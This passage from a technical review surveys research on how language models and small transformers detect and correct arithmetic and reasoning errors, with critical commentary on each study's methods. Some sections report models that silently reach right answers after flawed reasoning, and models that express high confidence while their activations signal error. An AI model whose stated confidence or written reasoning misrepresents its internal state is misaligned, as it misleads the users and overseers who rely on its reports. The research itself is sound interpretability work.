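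Fine-tuning a network that had already learned from error-free solutions worked less well. Ye and colleagues first used LoRA, which uses less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. With a 20% chance of mistakes, accuracy on the hardest problems ended up between 63% and 79%, depending mainly on the size of the additions, so the best result barely improved on the original 78%. Updating all the weights worked, raising accuracy to 88%, but it took as much data as the original training and so amounted to a second round of pretraining.

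It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from going back. Ye and colleagues also tried cruder data, in which the "mistake" was a later line of the same solution, whether or not the network could already have calculated it. This worked almost as well, with 91% accuracy on the hardest problems. The inserted lines may partly teach the network what not to calculate yet, which would help even if it never went back. Blocking the marker when testing the trained network would show how much it needs the corrections.

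The task also requires only a simple form of correction. The network abandons a line before calculating anything, then picks another quantity from a limited set. It never has to detect an arithmetic error, such as 2×9 = 17, and redo the calculation.

### Injected errors and real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach that harder skill. They fine-tuned three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model learned from correct solutions only. For the other, 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. The researchers followed each error with a one-sentence admission of the mistake and then the correct step. They left the errors themselves out of the training loss.

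In the test, the model continues a solution that was cut off right after its first error. Some of the errors were injected. The "real" errors were made by the version trained on correct solutions, which is closely related to the model being tested but not the same.

| Model and task | Recognizes injected errors | Recognizes real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
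| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognizing an error was also easier than fixing it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of injected errors. It recognized 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, and it repeated a quarter of those it failed to correct. Wu and colleagues write that a model that admits a mistake without fixing it almost always repeats it, but their figures suggest that Qwen did so in at most about 40% of such cases on multiplication.

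To test whether differences between the injected and real errors could explain this result, the researchers collected 100 solutions with a real multiplication error from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for the same step. At least 95% of the real errors exactly matched one of the injected errors. The researchers conclude that covering the real errors is not enough, and that a model has to train on the mistakes it makes in context, as it does in reinforcement learning.

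The coverage figures are only for multiplication, so they can't be compared with the drop from 94% to 8%, which is for Sudoku. Gemma's multiplication results are better evidence, because recognition fell from 83% to 20% despite 99% coverage. Coverage is also a weak standard, since one match in 10,000 draws is enough to count. The injector would produce the model's exact error more than 15% of the time in about 70% of Qwen's solutions, compared with about 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also recognized far more of its real errors. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but this suggests that it matters how often a model's typical errors appear in training, not only whether they appear.

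Another reason is that real errors tend to occur in steps the model finds hard. Suppose a model checks a step by recalculating it and comparing the results. An injected error is usually in a step the model can do correctly, so the results will differ. But if the error is real, the model may well make the same mistake again, and the check will then miss it, even if it looks identical to an injected error.

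Sudoku was meant to avoid this problem, because checking a move against the rules is easier than finding one. However, a move counted as correct only if it filled a cell with exactly one possible number. A move that broke no visible rule could still be an error, so checking was harder than comparing the move with the rules.

Training on injected errors raised Qwen's and Llama's accuracy on Sudoku by roughly 10 points. Qwen recognized only 8% of its real errors in Sudoku, so the gain probably didn't come from correcting them. Perhaps the training made the models better at choosing moves in the first place, as may also have happened in the iGSM experiment.

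Wu and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn one circuit to calculate a step and another to check it, without learning to change the calculation based on the check.

### Rejecting a step and trying again

A designer can ensure that a model's checks affect its reasoning by building the response to them into the system. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers of 1, 4 and 16 million weights in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. Their network writes a step, then labels it correct or incorrect. If the label is "incorrect", a simple program discards the step and the network tries again from the same point.

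For multiplication, each step turns one digit of a factor into 0 and adds its contribution to a running total:

23×14 + 0 → 23×10 + 92 → 23×0 + 322

The network receives only the current expression, so it never has to search a long trace. The researchers trained it to check steps by having it attempt problems and using a program to label its steps. It was therefore trained on its own mistakes, unlike the models of Wu and colleagues.

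#### When does checking help?

Yu and colleagues prove a condition for a simplified problem with n steps, in which a wrong step that the network accepts always leads to a wrong answer. Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, e₋ the probability that the network rejects a right step, and e₊ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, checking makes the final answer at least as accurate if and only if

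e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

Accuracy is unchanged when the sum is exactly 1.

The reason is fairly simple. Without checking, all n steps are right with probability μⁿ. With checking, the network tries until it accepts a step, and the accepted step is right with probability

r = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is at least μ exactly when 1 − e₋ ≥ e₊, that is, when the network is at least as likely to accept a right step as a wrong one. A checker that labels steps at random has e₋ + e₊ = 1, so it makes no difference.

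A rather poor checker can therefore be useful. Suppose a network gets 90% of its steps right on a problem with ten steps. Without checking, it solves the problem 35% of the time. If it rejects 20% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones, r, the share of accepted steps that are right, rises to 0.96, and it solves the problem 66% of the time. It then needs about 13 attempted steps instead of 10. A checker that misses 92% of wrong steps, as Qwen did on Sudoku, would raise r only from 0.90 to about 0.91, even if it never rejected a right step.

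The theorem assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. The iGSM experiment suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. The probe missed about 40% of mistakes and raised few false alarms, so by the formula, retrying should have lifted accuracy from 78% to about 90%, but it reached only 80%. Part of the shortfall may come from the limit of ten retries, but a network that has just made a mistake is probably more likely than usual to make another at the same point. Retrying then continues until the network makes a mistake that the probe misses. Yu and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where a rejection lowers the chance that the next attempt is right, and find that the network can then tolerate fewer rejections of right steps.

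#### What the tiny networks learned

In the experiments, checking and retrying improved accuracy on hard problems for the 4- and 16-million-weight networks. The smallest networks did not benefit. In multiplication, one of them rejected too many right steps, and the hard Sudoku puzzles were beyond them altogether. The best Sudoku network, with only 4 million weights, did as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, and the best multiplication network beat DeepSeek-R1 on numbers of up to eight digits, the range it had trained on. (Both are large language models from early 2025.)

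Learning to check made networks of the two smaller sizes considerably more accurate at multiplication, even when they did no checking at test time. This supports the suspicion that some of the gains from training on errors come from better first attempts. Yu and colleagues think the extra task improves the network's internal representations.

They also tried a version that can undo earlier steps. After several rejections at the same point, the program goes back and rejects the step before it. This helped in Sudoku, where an early mistake tends to produce a board that visibly breaks the rules, but not in multiplication, where a wrong running total looks like any other number.

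Finally, the researchers applied GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy rose on hard problems of the kind used in training but hardly changed on longer ones. In multiplication, the networks rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing right steps from wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts during training. Rejecting a right step wastes an attempt, and training can make a network more lenient by adjusting a few weights near its output.

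In separate runs, the networks could choose whether to check a step. Reinforcement learning made them check much more often when the researchers sampled their attempts with extra randomness, but not with the ordinary amount. Yu and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning encourages checking when a retry has a real chance of producing something different.

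## What inside a network compares one result with another?

A network can detect a contradiction either by recomputing a result and comparing it with the written one, or by matching two numbers already in the text. In "18−19 = 96, so the answer is 95", the last two numbers differ, so matching them exposes the error without any arithmetic. Matching can't expose the error in 2×9−19 → 40−19 →, because the 18 that conflicts with the 40 doesn't appear in the text. A network in the mixed mode, which gives a near-uniform output after such a chain, must have computed at least the product 2×9.

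Matching also misses any error repeated later in the solution. If a solution contains a wrong sum and repeats it in the answer, the two numbers agree.

Either kind of check has to bring together information from different places in the text. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Each layer has several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

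### Two contrasts in the arithmetic network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of a check in the last layer of their small transformer. At each stage of training, they measured how differently the network processed consistent chains and chains whose step contained a random number.

Their hidden-state contrast uses the last layer's output at the answer position, which is a list of numbers. Call it h⁺ for a consistent chain and h⁻ for an inconsistent one:

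HSC = average of | max|h⁺| − max|h⁻| |

Here max|h| is the largest number in the list, ignoring signs. If it is 9 for the consistent chain and 4 for the inconsistent one, the pair contributes 5.

The attention contrast uses the scores that the last layer turns into attention weights. These form a table S = H W Hᵀ with one score for each pair of positions, where H contains the activations entering the layer and W is a matrix of learned weights:

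AC = average of ‖S⁺ − S⁻‖

The double bars stand for the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The contrast is large if the scores for the two chains differ greatly.

In the run with ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, both contrasts rose sharply around the mixed mode, then fell as the network switched to answering from the prompt. The hidden-state contrast changed similarly with modulus 83. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network encodes a consistency check internally.

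The timing fits, but these are only correlations. The researchers did not remove or replace any component to see whether the flat output depended on it.

The hidden-state contrast may also add little to what the output already shows. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction, and the mixed mode is the only one in which that prediction is much less confident after an inconsistent chain than after a consistent one. We therefore expect the contrast to rise and fall with the flatness of the output, whatever mechanism produces it. The attention contrast is measured slightly earlier in the computation, but it can include differences that have no effect. For example, adding the same amount to all of one position's attention scores doesn't change its attention weights.

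Both measures also need a baseline, because two consistent chains with different numbers might have largest values of 9 and 7, which would give a contrast of 2 without any contradiction. Measuring pairs of consistent chains would show how much of each contrast comes from ordinary variation.

Activation patching could directly test whether the network compares the product it computes with the written step. One could run the network on 5×8−19, where the product is 40, and copy a few activations at a time from that run into the run on 2×9−19 → 40−19 →. If copying some of them changed the output from a flat distribution to a confident 21, those activations would probably carry the product used in the comparison.

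### Heads that match digits

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) intervened on components in four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They gave the models short word problems with worked solutions, such as one in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The prompt ends just before the verdict on the solution, which the model has to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

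The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that were identical except for one error. The error was either in the sum, as in "5+8=16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", or in the final answer, as in "5+8=13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". They used eight wordings, with 6,000 pairs for each wording and type of error. To study how the models detect errors, they kept only pairs in which the model judged both solutions correctly.

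They then searched for the circuit, the small set of connections between components that accounts for the verdict. Activation patching from the flawed prompt to the flawless one could test each connection, but a model has far too many to test one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (activation on flawed prompt − activation on flawless prompt) × slope

The slope is how quickly the verdict changes as that activation changes. If an activation differs by 2 between the prompts and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. The method needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes. The result is approximate because the slope may change between the two activation values.

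For each wording, Bertolazzi and colleagues added connections in order of estimated effect until the circuit alone reproduced the full model's preference between the two verdicts to within 1%. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in the circuit for errors in the final answer under all eight wordings. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

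Several attention heads in these circuits linked matching digits in the sum and the final answer with high attention. The researchers call them consistency heads. All the sums and errors lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can differ. The heads linked both digits when the sum and the final answer were both 13 or both 16, but only the first digits when one was 13 and the other 16. Other heads showed the opposite pattern, giving high attention to numbers that differ.

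#### When both numbers are wrong

If the models rely on matching, they should accept "5+8=16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because the two 16s agree, and the models mostly do accept it. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
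| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

A pair counts only if the model rejects the flawed solution and accepts the flawless one. A model that chose at random would score 25%, and one that accepted everything would score 0. The model specialized in mathematics was the best at finding single errors and the worst at finding repeated ones. Checking the addition apparently contributed little to its near-perfect scores in the first two columns.

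To test the heads directly, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B while it processed a solution with the same error in both places. The new patterns came from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then rejected many more of the flawed solutions. Replacing the patterns of a few such heads also substantially improved accuracy in the other three models.

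This shows that the heads can change the verdict, but it exaggerates their normal influence because the researchers multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. Attention weights normally add up to 1 at each position, so these heads contributed about three times as much as they usually could.

A circuit found on correct judgments also may not explain mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an older language model, must work out which of two people receives something. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Adding omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14% to 75%. The evidence that the consistency heads help explain errors is stronger than for most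 circuits, because they led to a correct prediction about a specific type of mistake, but they may be only part of the reason for it.

### The check comes before the sum

All four models gave the right sum every time they had to complete "5+8=", so they did not fail because the addition was too hard. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the sum becomes available too late for the check to use.

They repeated the circuit search for addition, using pairs such as "5+8=" and "3+9=", and found most of the important connections in the higher layers. They also trained probes to read the correct sum from activations when the text contained a wrong one. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. The six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar delay in step-by-step solutions, where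 error detectors performed near chance until about layer 15.

The order matters because information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers. A head in layer 12 can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 22 computed there. The model could compare the results in its last few layers instead, but its poor performance on repeated errors suggests that it usually doesn't.

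To bridge this gap, the researchers added the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to those in layer 1 at the second digit. The network predicts the next token at every position, so at the 1 of "16" it is predicting the second digit, and its upper layers should contain the correct digit, 3. Adding their activations to layer 1 at the written 6 lets the middle layers use both digits.

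Accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The scoring by pairs makes this result more convincing, because if the added activations had merely disrupted the model and made it reject everything, it would have rejected the flawless solutions too and scored 0.

The experiment supports the idea that the right sum was present but came too late. It doesn't show that the model switched to a different kind of check, because the middle layers may still have been matching digits, with the right digit now among those available to match.

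If so, writing the sum out again could have much the same effect, because written numbers enter the network at its first layer. A line such as "check: 5+8=13" would put the 13 where the consistency heads could use it. Writing a step could then help the model check a result even when it can do the arithmetic without that step. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this.

Timing may not be the whole explanation, though. The probes had moderate success in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which, as we would expect, was the best at detecting repeated errors, but also in those of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which was the worst. Adding activations from a higher layer also helped Llama-3.2-3B much less than the other models, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of their method. Llama also does not split numbers into digits, so taking the second digit from the position of the first may not work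 for it.

All these results are for sums of two single-digit numbers. A larger model might finish such a sum in an earlier layer, or check it in a later one.

### Finding the check in a number game

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its own attempts at CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the game using reinforcement learning. When given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 with a target of 28, the model tries combinations and labels each failure "(not 28)". When it reaches 40×14/20 = 28, it writes "(this works)".

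The model has to calculate the result of each attempt, but it can check that result just by matching it against the target, because both are in the text. The researchers chose the game partly because this meant they knew where to look.

The analysis started from the label and worked backward. A probe trained on activations just before the label could distinguish successful from failed attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could also change the label. In one example with the target 46, this made the model accept 52.

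The researchers used the probe to find parts of the feed-forward blocks that push the activations toward either label. Many of these parts also raise the probability of words such as "success" or "failed", in English or Chinese. Switching off the parts associated with success made the model less certain, but it still tended to accept correct solutions, so something else must also have supported that verdict.

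Lee and colleagues then worked forward from the prompt. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had reached it. The researchers took 300 problems that the model had previously solved and confirmed, and disabled these heads whenever it was about to label an attempt. With the heads disabled, the model rejected its correct solutions almost every time and kept searching.

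To narrow down the set, they ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each one's output weights would activate the success-related parts of the feed-forward blocks. They then disabled the heads in that order until the model failed to confirm any of its solutions, which took only three heads, all in layer 17. With those three disabled, activity in most of the success-related parts fell to around zero or below.

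These three heads are one of several sets that work. Ranking the heads in other ways led to sets of 6 to 17. (For one ranking, the paper's table gives a set size of 100, but it lists only six heads, and there were only 33 candidates.) One head, number 14 in layer 17, appears in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the heads as a necessary component of a circuit that may be larger.

#### What do the three heads do?

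The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to accept a correct solution, but not that the comparison takes place in them. They could carry the target to the current position, where another component compares it with the result. A model without access to the target might well reject everything, because most attempts in the game fail.

This remains unclear because the researchers selected the heads by looking at attention only when the result was correct, so a head that always attends to the target would also qualify. Measuring the same heads after wrong results would show whether their attention depends on a match, as it does in the consistency heads.

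Disabling a head by setting its output to zero can also mislead, because it puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, and some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar state (Huang, 2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*). Huang found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal impaired a copying task far more than the removal of random heads or of other heads from the same layers, but found no reliable evidence that the damage was specific to copying. The difference from a control task was only suggestive in the main run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274).

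Huang also found that a common programming error zeroes a mixture of heads instead of the intended one. The error completely changed which five heads seemed most important. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the heads' own output weights to zero. They also compared their results with those from randomly chosen heads, but not specifically with other heads in layer 17. General damage to the model seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the model kept producing new attempts.

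#### Larger and less specialized models

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the original Qwen2.5-3B, before it was trained on CountDown, and gave it five worked examples. Disabling the larger set of heads again stopped the model from confirming correct solutions, at least at first, but disabling only three heads did so less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

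DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, was harder to disrupt. The researchers had to disable 351 of its 1,920 heads, and even then it usually labeled the correct solution a failure and then corrected itself. They think this hints at a larger circuit. But they disabled the heads only when the model was about to give a label, so the heads may have been working again by the time it wrote the correction. Keeping them disabled throughout would show which explanation is right, if the model could still write coherent text.

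### Checks with nothing to match

Lee and colleagues distinguish checks against something in the text, as in CountDown, from checks against a model's general knowledge. Trivia questions need the second kind, because the prompt does not contain the right answer.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing any reasoning, then judged whether each answer was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected about a third of its errors.

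The probability that the model had given to its answer did not predict which errors it would detect (AUROC 0.48), but a probe of its activations at the line break just after the answer predicted them very well (0.96). A transformer can't use later text when it computes those activations, so the relevant information was there before the model was asked to check its answer.

This information also affected the verdict. When the researchers corrupted the activations that represented the answer, the model became worse at detecting its errors, and restoring the activations at the line break brought the ability back. They found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

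Kumaran and colleagues compare this check to recognition rather than recall. A person who can't recall the right name may still sense that the one they came up with is wrong. Similarly, a model may be able to judge how well a finished answer fits the question even if it could not produce a better one. This would differ from both matching digits and repeating the original computation. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning tasks, so it is unknown whether a similar signal would follow a wrong sum such as 5+8=16.

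## What do pretrained language models do with a wrong intermediate result?

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. Suppose a language model's reasoning contains the line 3+4=6. The model can respond to this error in four ways.

| Response | What the model writes next |
|---|---|
| Carry the error forward | 16−6=10, so $20 |
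| Correct it openly | 3+4 is actually 7, so $18 |
| Answer correctly but leave the error in the text | $18, with no mention of the 6 |
| Express doubt | a remark that a step may be wrong, or a low confidence rating |

Expressing doubt is the closest verbal equivalent of the arithmetic networks' near-uniform output. A correct answer that doesn't mention the error is the hardest response to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error or may never have used the line containing it.

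### Errors planted in the thinking

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in reasoning models, which write out their thinking and then a separate answer. GPT-5 wrote the first few lines of a solution and stopped right after a wrong sum. The researchers put these lines at the start of the model's thinking and let it continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. A verifier model then checked the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

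On GSM8K, the R1 models corrected the error in their thinking in under 6% of cases, yet they gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% (8B), 77% (14B) and 74% (32B). On the harder MATH500 problems, they did so in between 41% and 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking much more often, on 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of MATH500 problems. It gave the right answer after wrong thinking on 20% of GSM8K problems and on either 10.8% or 5.8% of MATH500 problems (the paper gives both figures).

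Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction and believe their paper is the first to document them. But *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) had already distinguished between faithful and unfaithful recovery from errors in a trace, and reported evidence that the two have different mechanisms.

The models rarely recovered from their own errors. In ordinary runs, they gave a right answer after wrong thinking on at most 1.9% of problems. The recovery rate per error was higher, because their thinking was right on most problems. On GSM8K, R1-8B's thinking was wrong on 17.5% of problems, including 1.9% where its answer was still right. It therefore recovered from about 11% of its errors. The rate was between 0% and 9% for the other three models on GSM8K and for all four on MATH500. All these rates are far below the rate for planted errors.

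### Did the models find the error or solve the problem again?

Phan and colleagues infer that the models detected the planted errors internally. They also consider two simpler explanations, that the models may have memorized the answers or may have ignored the thinking and solved the problem again. The table shows how often, in percent, a right answer followed wrong thinking in several versions of the GSM8K experiment.

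| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 55 | 77 | 74 |
| New numbers, names and settings | 49 | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| Question hidden before the answer | 12 | 41 | 62 | 67 |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12 | 32 | 55 | 63 |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 81 | 67 | 78 | 80 |

Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the models recovered about as often on new problems as on the originals, or more often. GPT-5 wrote the new problems by changing the originals. For example, it turned a problem about Janet's eggs into one about Carlos's oranges with a different answer.

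It is harder to rule out that the models solved the problem again. Even with the question hidden, they had its numbers, because the flawed thinking repeats them. In the printed example, the thinking contains the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the $2, so the model can add 3 and 4 again. The required opening phrase doesn't force a model to rely on its thinking either. In the example, R1-32B writes the phrase and then redoes all the sums.

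These answers are worked solutions, with 3+4=7, 16−7=9 and 9×2=18 written out. R1-32B also wrote almost the same solution after its own correct thinking. If this example is typical, the model solves the problem a second time whether or not its thinking contains an error. That would also explain why it seldom recovers from its own errors, since a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again.

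Hidden self-correction and skip-step reasoning look the same in the thinking. Calling the behavior self-correction also implies that the model's response depends on the mismatch between the 6 and the true sum, which the experiments with altered prompts don't show. Making the models give a single number as soon as the thinking ends would be a useful further test. If they still answered 18, they must have worked it out in their activations, though even that could be skip-step reasoning.

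The last row of the table needs a different explanation. Qwen3-4B's silent recoveries rose from 20% to 81% when its thinking ended early. It could no longer correct the error in its thinking, so many runs that would have counted as open corrections counted as silent recoveries instead.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of detection in the activations. For each of 1,000 training problems, they compared an ordinary run with a run that contained a planted error, where both ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and defined the critique vector as the average difference:

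v = average of (h_planted − h_ordinary)

A probe could distinguish the two kinds of run almost perfectly. The researchers also calculated that the vector makes words such as "Wait" and "however" more likely in R1-32B, and words such as "wrongly" and "Nope" more likely in Qwen3-4B.

These words are consistent with a mechanism for detecting errors, but also with any answer that contradicts the text before it. After a planted error, the model writes a 7 where its thinking has a 6, a contradiction that doesn't occur in an ordinary run. The vector could therefore result from the model solving the problem again rather than cause it to do so.

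The researchers were concerned that the probe might only be detecting the planted text, so they tested it on runs in which the planted error had led to a wrong answer. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recovered, which they consider close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the probe's only other category was ordinary runs without errors, so a probe that responded only to recovery should have classified nearly all the failed runs as ordinary. This suggests that the probe responds partly to the planted text. It must also respond to the outcome, because it classified at least 98.6% of the successful runs as recovered.

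A second probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, distinguished successful runs from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Training only on these runs avoids the problem with the planted text, but the answers still differ, since only the successful runs contain the right sums.

Steering gives better evidence because it tests whether the vector changes what the model does. The researchers added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model was writing:

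h′ = h + αv

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. Positive steering also made all four models about 2 percentage points more accurate at finding errors in other solutions on the ProcessBench benchmark. Adding the activations for the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect.

So the vector seems to make models check more, but we can't conclude that it causes the silent recoveries, because steering may work by producing open corrections. In one printed example, the planted error is 5×8=30, and the steered model writes "Wait" and corrects the product to 40. Counting silent and open corrections separately would show which kind steering increases.

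The effect on ordinary problems was small. Positive steering changed accuracy on unaltered MATH500 problems by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. (The paper also reports gains on unaltered GSM8K problems, but it puts Qwen3-4B's accuracy without steering at 58% there and at 96% in another table.)

### Harder problems make errors spread

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model is much more likely to carry an error forward on problems that are hard for it. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its solution, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. In GSM8K solutions, they changed a number or an operator. In solutions to MMLU, which tests knowledge in many school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement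 that a wrong option is correct. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without errors | Ignores the error | Corrects it openly | Carries it forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The split between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable because a language model classified the responses, and its classifications depended on its instructions. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions, the share of recoveries classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators often found no explicit correction in responses that the model had labeled as containing one.

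The last column is more reliable because the annotators agreed on every case of an error carried forward. On BIG-Bench Hard, they found such cases in 24% of a random sample, compared with 44% under the original labels. This was still more than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, where Gemma carried 64.5% of the errors forward. In a statistical model of all their results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for only 0.8%. But error type mattered a great deal within the harder arithmetic task, where false claims in words spread only 18.6% of the time. The errors most likely to spread were wrong numbers in calculations that the model found hard.

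This matches the pattern in smaller networks, which relied on a written step if it made the rest of the problem much easier. Gemma also carried forward early errors more often than late ones. Across the three benchmarks, it carried forward 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through a solution and 22.5% of those placed three quarters through.

Where the error is placed may also explain why Jia and Mu's results seem to conflict with those of Phan and colleagues. Jia and Mu found that a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 carried only 5% of errors forward on GSM8K, whereas the R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested almost never corrected errors in their thinking. But Jia and Mu altered the solution that the model writes after its thinking, by which point it had probably already found the right result.

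### Do models register their own errors?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors that models made on their own. They had each of nine models solve 100 MATH-500 problems. For each model, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the answer was wrong.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. For the other four models tested on new problems, it scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The remaining four models have only cross-validation scores, which come from repeatedly holding out part of the 100 training problems. The highest was 0.98, for a model with 72 billion weights. Cross-validation can overstate how well the probe does on new problems, since for the smallest model it scored 0.92 in cross-validation but only 0.72 on new problems.

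The models' stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in them.

A classifier trained on word frequencies in the first step tested whether the same information was visible in the text. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe of the activations at that step. This is a weak test, since word frequencies can't show whether a sum is right and the classifier saw none of the later steps. A reader who checked the arithmetic might do much better.

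The paper also gives two different scores for the probe on full traces, 0.95 in one place and 0.80 in another, where the test used only 89 problems. The claim that the first step provides 98% of the full-trace performance relies on the lower score. With 0.95, the share would be 83%.

The probe may be detecting problem difficulty instead of errors, since it does fairly well after one step, when the model may not have made a mistake yet. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces had higher error scores on average. In their table, the gap was 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.13 and 0.69 for three other models, but their text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83.

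If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a gap of 0.55 means the probe would rank a wrong trace above a right one for the same problem only about 65% of the time. Much of its success therefore seems to come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

#### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe to make the models more accurate:

- **Steering.** They removed the probe's error direction from the activations while the model was writing. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting cost Qwen2.5-3B 6 points.
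- **Selection.** They generated 12 traces per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. This gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. On 88% of problems, at least one trace was right.
- **Revision.** They asked the models to try again. Doing so on every problem cost 3 points, and doing so only when the answer was actually wrong gained 1.
- **Patching.** They copied activations from a right trace into a new run. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and to 0% when they blended the two sets of activations equally.

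They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The selection result suggests a simpler problem, which is that the probe they used may mainly measure difficulty. Choosing among finished traces requires no change to the model's computation, only a probe that can recognize the correct ones. A probe that ranked traces for the same problem correctly 95% of the time would have come close to 88%, but theirs did not.

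The patching result is also uncertain. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but that is a change from only 5 to 7 successes out of 15.

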